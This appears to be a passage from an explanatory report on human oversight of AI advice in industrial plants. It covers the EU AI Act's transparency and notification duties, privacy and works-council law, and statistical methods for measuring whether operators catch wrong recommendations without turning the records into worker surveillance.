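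A second instrument helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. If two gauges each stick during one tank filling in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will stick during the same filling about once in a million. If one failure in ten instead comes from a shared cause, such as bad maintenance, both will stick about once in 10,000 fillings, a hundred times as often. The three alarms at Buncefield depended entirely on the gauge, so they added no protection if it stuck.

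People can also relax because a backup exists. At Buncefield, the gauges were unreliable and the switch failed often, and each one's faults made the depot more dependent on the other. Managers did not look at the two together. A plant that adds a second reading therefore has to test it and restore it to working order afterwards.

A second gauge means more equipment to maintain and more disagreements to resolve. Two gauges that each stick once in 1,000 fillings will produce a mismatch about twice in 1,000, and somebody has to find out which is wrong. Most mismatches will be harmless, and operators who see too many may start to ignore them, as with other alarms that are usually false. But a mismatch gives operators something specific to investigate, while general vigilance requires them to keep looking when nothing seems wrong. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people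 can't keep that up for more than about half an hour.

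## What must workers be told, and how can a plant check that it helps?

The supervisors at Buncefield needed to see the pipeline's flow rate but could not. Laws on workplace technology rarely require employers to share such data. They mostly require employers to tell workers that a system exists, and sometimes what it is for and who will see its records.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles matter most to operators:

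- Article 13 requires the supplier to provide instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and how to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they should stay aware of.
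- Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

The instructions go to the employer, and operators have no right to a copy under Article 13. However, an employer could hardly train anyone to oversee the system without passing on some of the information in them.

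None of these three duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, such as managing workers, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

Many systems will be exempt even then. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly, and new units of the same model are also exempt. A mill could apparently buy software for scoring workers in 2029 without having to notify them under Article 26, as long as the supplier had sold the first unit before December 2027 and had not significantly changed the design since.

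Employers already have a weaker duty, which covers ordinary AI systems too, to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Which plant systems count as high-risk

| AI system in a paper mill | High-risk? | Rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that finds spots in the paper | Normally no | |
| Software that saves steam | Normally no | |
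| Software that allocates shifts by past performance | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety shutdown for a steam boiler | Yes, if the boiler needs an outside assessment | August 2, 2028 |
| Guard that stops a winder when someone reaches in | Yes, if the machine needs an outside assessment | Through machinery law, by August 2, 2028 |

Under the 2026 regulation, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control or performance optimization is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Steam-saving software could therefore count as a safety component if an error in it could over-pressurize a dryer. From December 2027, AI safety components in public electricity, gas, heating or water supply also count as high-risk.

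The regulation removed machinery from the AI Act's direct rules and requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to write matching requirements into machinery law. Those requirements must reflect Articles 13 and 14, so the supplier of the winder guard will have to provide instructions and a means of oversight. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so the employer's duty to notify workers does not extend to machinery.

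For production monitoring, the important category is AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behavior. A neighboring category covers AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this second category broadly, including cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output.

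The examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page show where the limits might fall. A scheduler that gives the best shifts to the highest performers is high-risk. A courier company's system for spotting misrouted parcels is not high-risk, because it alerts only the employee in charge and does not evaluate anyone. A manufacturer's system that compiles monthly attendance reports is in the category but is exempt, because it only organizes what employees entered themselves.

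A production monitoring system may or may not qualify for the exemption. If its AI detects an unusual pattern of stops and alerts the crew, it resembles the parcel system. If it also ranks the operators for their manager, it evaluates their performance and probably won't qualify. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*, a system on the high-risk list can't be exempt if it profiles people, for instance by automatically evaluating their work performance. Software that only counts reels and stops may not be AI, in which case the Act doesn't apply.

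### Privacy law, works councils and Connecticut

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to monitoring with or without AI. An employer that collects data about identifiable workers must tell them why, who will receive it and how long the employer will keep it. Workers can ask for a copy of their own data. If the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the employer must assess its effects before starting.

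Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technical devices for monitoring workers' behavior or performance. The employer needs the council's agreement, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't reach one. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. This is the strongest of these rights because the council can bargain over who sees the data as well as ask for information, but it helps only workers who have a council.

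In the US state of Connecticut, employers, including factories, must give workers prior written notice of the types of electronic monitoring they may use. The law covers nearly any collection of information about employees' activities on the employer's premises, other than by direct observation. There are some exceptions, such as investigations of suspected misconduct.

| Rule | What workers or their representatives get | Does it open the production records to the crew? |
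|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Notice that they will be subject to a high-risk system | No |
| GDPR, duty to inform | Purpose, recipients and storage period | No |
| GDPR, right of access | A copy of their own personal data | Only data about themselves |
| Works Constitution Act | A say in whether and how the employer uses the system | Only if the agreement provides for it |
| Connecticut law | Written notice of the types of monitoring | No |

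An employer can meet every duty to give notice even if the crew sees only its own score. The right of access is more useful, but the employer can take up to a month to supply a copy, which is too late to help during a shift. The right also doesn't cover data about machines alone, so the paper crew may not be able to use it to get records showing that a stop began with the pulp supply.

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, according to *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR. The right covers decisions that rest on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affect a person. A worker who lost a bonus through such a decision could ask what part the system played, but an operator could not use the right to find out why the software recommends replacing a roll.

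Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes a clause that lets countries protect workers more than the Act does and encourage collective agreements that do so. An agreement could promise crews the stoppage history, for example, but the plant would still have to test whether that history helped them judge the system's advice.

### What to record

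To test a new display, explanation or source of data, the plant needs three facts about each recommendation: what the system advised, what the operator decided, and what turned out to be true. It can then compare two rates before and after the change:

- the share of right advice that operators accepted
- the share of wrong advice that operators rejected.

Reliance has clearly improved if either the rate at which operators accept correct advice or the rate at which they reject wrong advice rises and the other does not fall. If one rises and the other falls, operators may only have become more or less inclined to agree with the system. The plant then has to weigh the two kinds of error, or measure sensitivity (how well operators distinguish correct advice from wrong advice) separately from bias (how readily they agree).

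The truth is usually the hardest of the three to get. When a crew replaces a roll on the software's advice, somebody has to inspect the old roll to find out whether it was failing. When an inspector passes a sheet, somebody has to look at it again, preferably without knowing what the AI advised. These checks need to include cases where the operator and the system agreed, because an operator who follows wrong advice agrees with it. Checking only the disagreements is less work, but it can't reveal over-reliance.

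Researchers often record a fourth fact, the operator's decision before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review did this. It separates an operator who took good advice from one who already had the right answer, and it shows when wrong advice changed a right decision. Two newer measures use only these disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of those where they began with a wrong answer and the AI was right.
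- Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept the right answer, out of those where they began with it and the AI was wrong.

Both measures have drawbacks in a plant. Having operators decide before they see the AI's advice can itself reduce their reliance on it, as it did among the veterinary radiologists, so taking the measurement can alter the result. They also ignore cases where the operator and the AI made the same mistake from the start, even though the customer still gets the torn sheet. A plant could collect first decisions in occasional exercises and use the two simpler rates for daily work.

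### Why trust scores and usage are not enough

Suppose a mill's software makes 1,500 recommendations in a month, of which 1,470 are right and 30 are wrong. The mill tries two new displays, A and B, for a month each.

| | Right advice accepted (of 1,470) | Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | All advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 1,323 | 15 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Display A | 1,323 | 24 | 88.6% | 89.8% |
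| Display B | 1,411 | 6 | 95.7% | 94.5% |

Display A is an improvement because operators catch 24 wrong recommendations instead of 15 and accept just as much good advice, yet usage falls slightly. Display B scores much higher on both usage and correct decisions, but operators using it miss four-fifths of the wrong advice.

B might still be the right choice. With B, workers reject right advice 88 fewer times than with A and accept wrong advice 18 more times, so A is better only if accepting wrong advice does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The mill can't make that comparison from a usage figure.

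Trust questionnaires can't show whether operators caught more errors. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not they can tell when it is wrong. Display A might even lower trust by making the software's errors easier to see. Questionnaires can still help explain a result, for instance by showing that nobody understood a new graph.

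Researchers have not fully settled on better measures either. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported overall accuracy, 13 measured over-reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance. Twenty used people without relevant expertise, and few tracked how reliance changed over time. A plant that tested its own operators for several months would collect evidence that this research mostly lacks.

### How many wrong cases are enough?

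A good system makes few mistakes, so the evidence about over-reliance builds up slowly. At 50 recommendations a day with 2% wrong, there is one wrong recommendation a day, and 30 of them take about a month. If operators reject 24 of the 30, the observed rate is 80%, and its approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

After a month, the mill would know only roughly how often operators catch bad advice, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 94%. With 1,470 right recommendations, it could estimate a 90% acceptance rate for good advice to within about 1.5 points.

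| Wrong cases | Time needed | Margin around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 month | 14 points |
| 80 | Nearly 3 months | 9 points |
| 246 | 8 months | 5 points |

Comparing two periods is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. If the rejection rate rose from 60% in one month to 80% in the next, the 20-point gain would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so it could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of that size, the mill would need about 80 wrong cases in each period, which would take more than five months in total.

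Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every case were independent. If a dirty lens causes three similar false flags in a row, an operator who recognizes one as false will probably recognize them all. Suppose the 30 cases came in ten groups of three like this, and decisions within a group had a correlation of 0.5. They would then give only as much information as about 15 independent cases, and the margin would grow from 14 points to 20.

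Other things can also change between the two periods. The supplier may update the software, or the mill may switch to a grade of paper on which errors are easier to see. A mill with two similar machines could install the new display on one first and use the other for comparison, much as Bernstein used the lines without curtains. With one machine, it could alternate the old and new displays by week, provided that the switching doesn't confuse the crews.

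### Adding test cases

A plant can speed this up by adding cases whose answers it already knows. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An inspection station could show stored pictures of paper with the AI's advice, some of it wrong.

If the mill adds four test cases a day, two with right advice and two with wrong, it collects 30 cases of wrong advice, including natural errors, in ten days instead of a month. The correct answer to each test case is known immediately, and the mill can use equally difficult pictures before and after the change.

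The test raises the share of wrong advice operators see from 2% to nearly 6%. This may make them more watchful, so the test could overstate how many errors they would catch without it. They may also learn to recognize the stored pictures, which is one reason to include some with right advice. The mill should report test cases and natural cases separately. If operators reject 90% of the wrong advice in tests but seem to catch a much smaller share in production, the test is probably too easy or too obvious.

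Operators should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones until they have decided. The software can show the answer right after each decision, before anyone scraps good paper. This also gives operators feedback they might never get from real cases. For live controls and safety alarms, test cases belong in a simulator, like the staged failures in training.

### When the test becomes another form of monitoring

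A record of every recommendation, decision and outcome also shows every mistake an operator made. Managers could use it to rank people, and operators who expect that will try to avoid blame. They may reject anything doubtful if managers blame them for accepting bad advice, or accept everything if managers blame them for overruling the software. In both cases, the plant's measurements would reflect fear of blame as well as the effect of the display.

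The log can also change the system's legal position. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that suggests busy areas to food couriers stays out of the high-risk category partly because the platform keeps no specific registry of who accepted the suggestions and doesn't penalize anyone for ignoring them. A mill that had AI score named operators on their decisions couldn't make that argument. In Germany, the log would probably need the works council's agreement, because it could be used to monitor performance.

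With so few cases, luck can make a good crew look bad, which is another reason for managers not to judge individuals. If five crews share the 30 wrong cases equally, each crew gets six. A crew that catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch three or fewer of its six about 10% of the time. If all five crews are that good, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will do that badly in any given month.

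After a year, each crew would have about 70 cases, which could be enough to reveal a large difference between crews. A plant that promises not to rank crews therefore has to keep that promise even when the data are good enough that a manager is tempted to break it. An employer may fairly want to find an operator who regularly accepts dangerous advice, but it can test for that in a simulator, where everyone faces the same cases and knows the purpose.

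Different people also need different parts of the record:

| Who | What they should see |
|---|---|
| Each operator | Their own decisions and the correct answers, in private |
| All crews | Which kinds of wrong advice get past people, with examples |
| Engineers and the supplier | The advice, readings, outcomes and reasons for rejection, without names |
| Managers | Combined results for each display, without crew rankings |
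| Workers' representatives | The combined results, the rules and a list of who has opened the records |

The plant should put the terms in writing before it collects any records. The terms should limit the use of the records to testing the system, rule out their use for pay, targets or discipline, and set a date for deleting the link between decisions and people. Analysts need to know which decisions came from the same person, but they can use a code instead of a name. Somebody outside the operators' chain of command should hold the key that matches codes to names.

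Replacing names with codes offers little protection in a small crew. If only one person inspects paper on the night shift, a time stamp identifies that person as surely as a name. The analysts could keep only the week of each record, although this would make it harder to study tiredness or handovers.

The employer also has to tell operators what it can't promise before they agree to the terms. Article 26 will require employers to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other law, such as privacy law, provides otherwise, and investigators may demand records after an accident. Operators should also be able to correct an entry, because if an engineer marks a sound recommendation as wrong, the operator who followed it will appear to have relied too much on the system.
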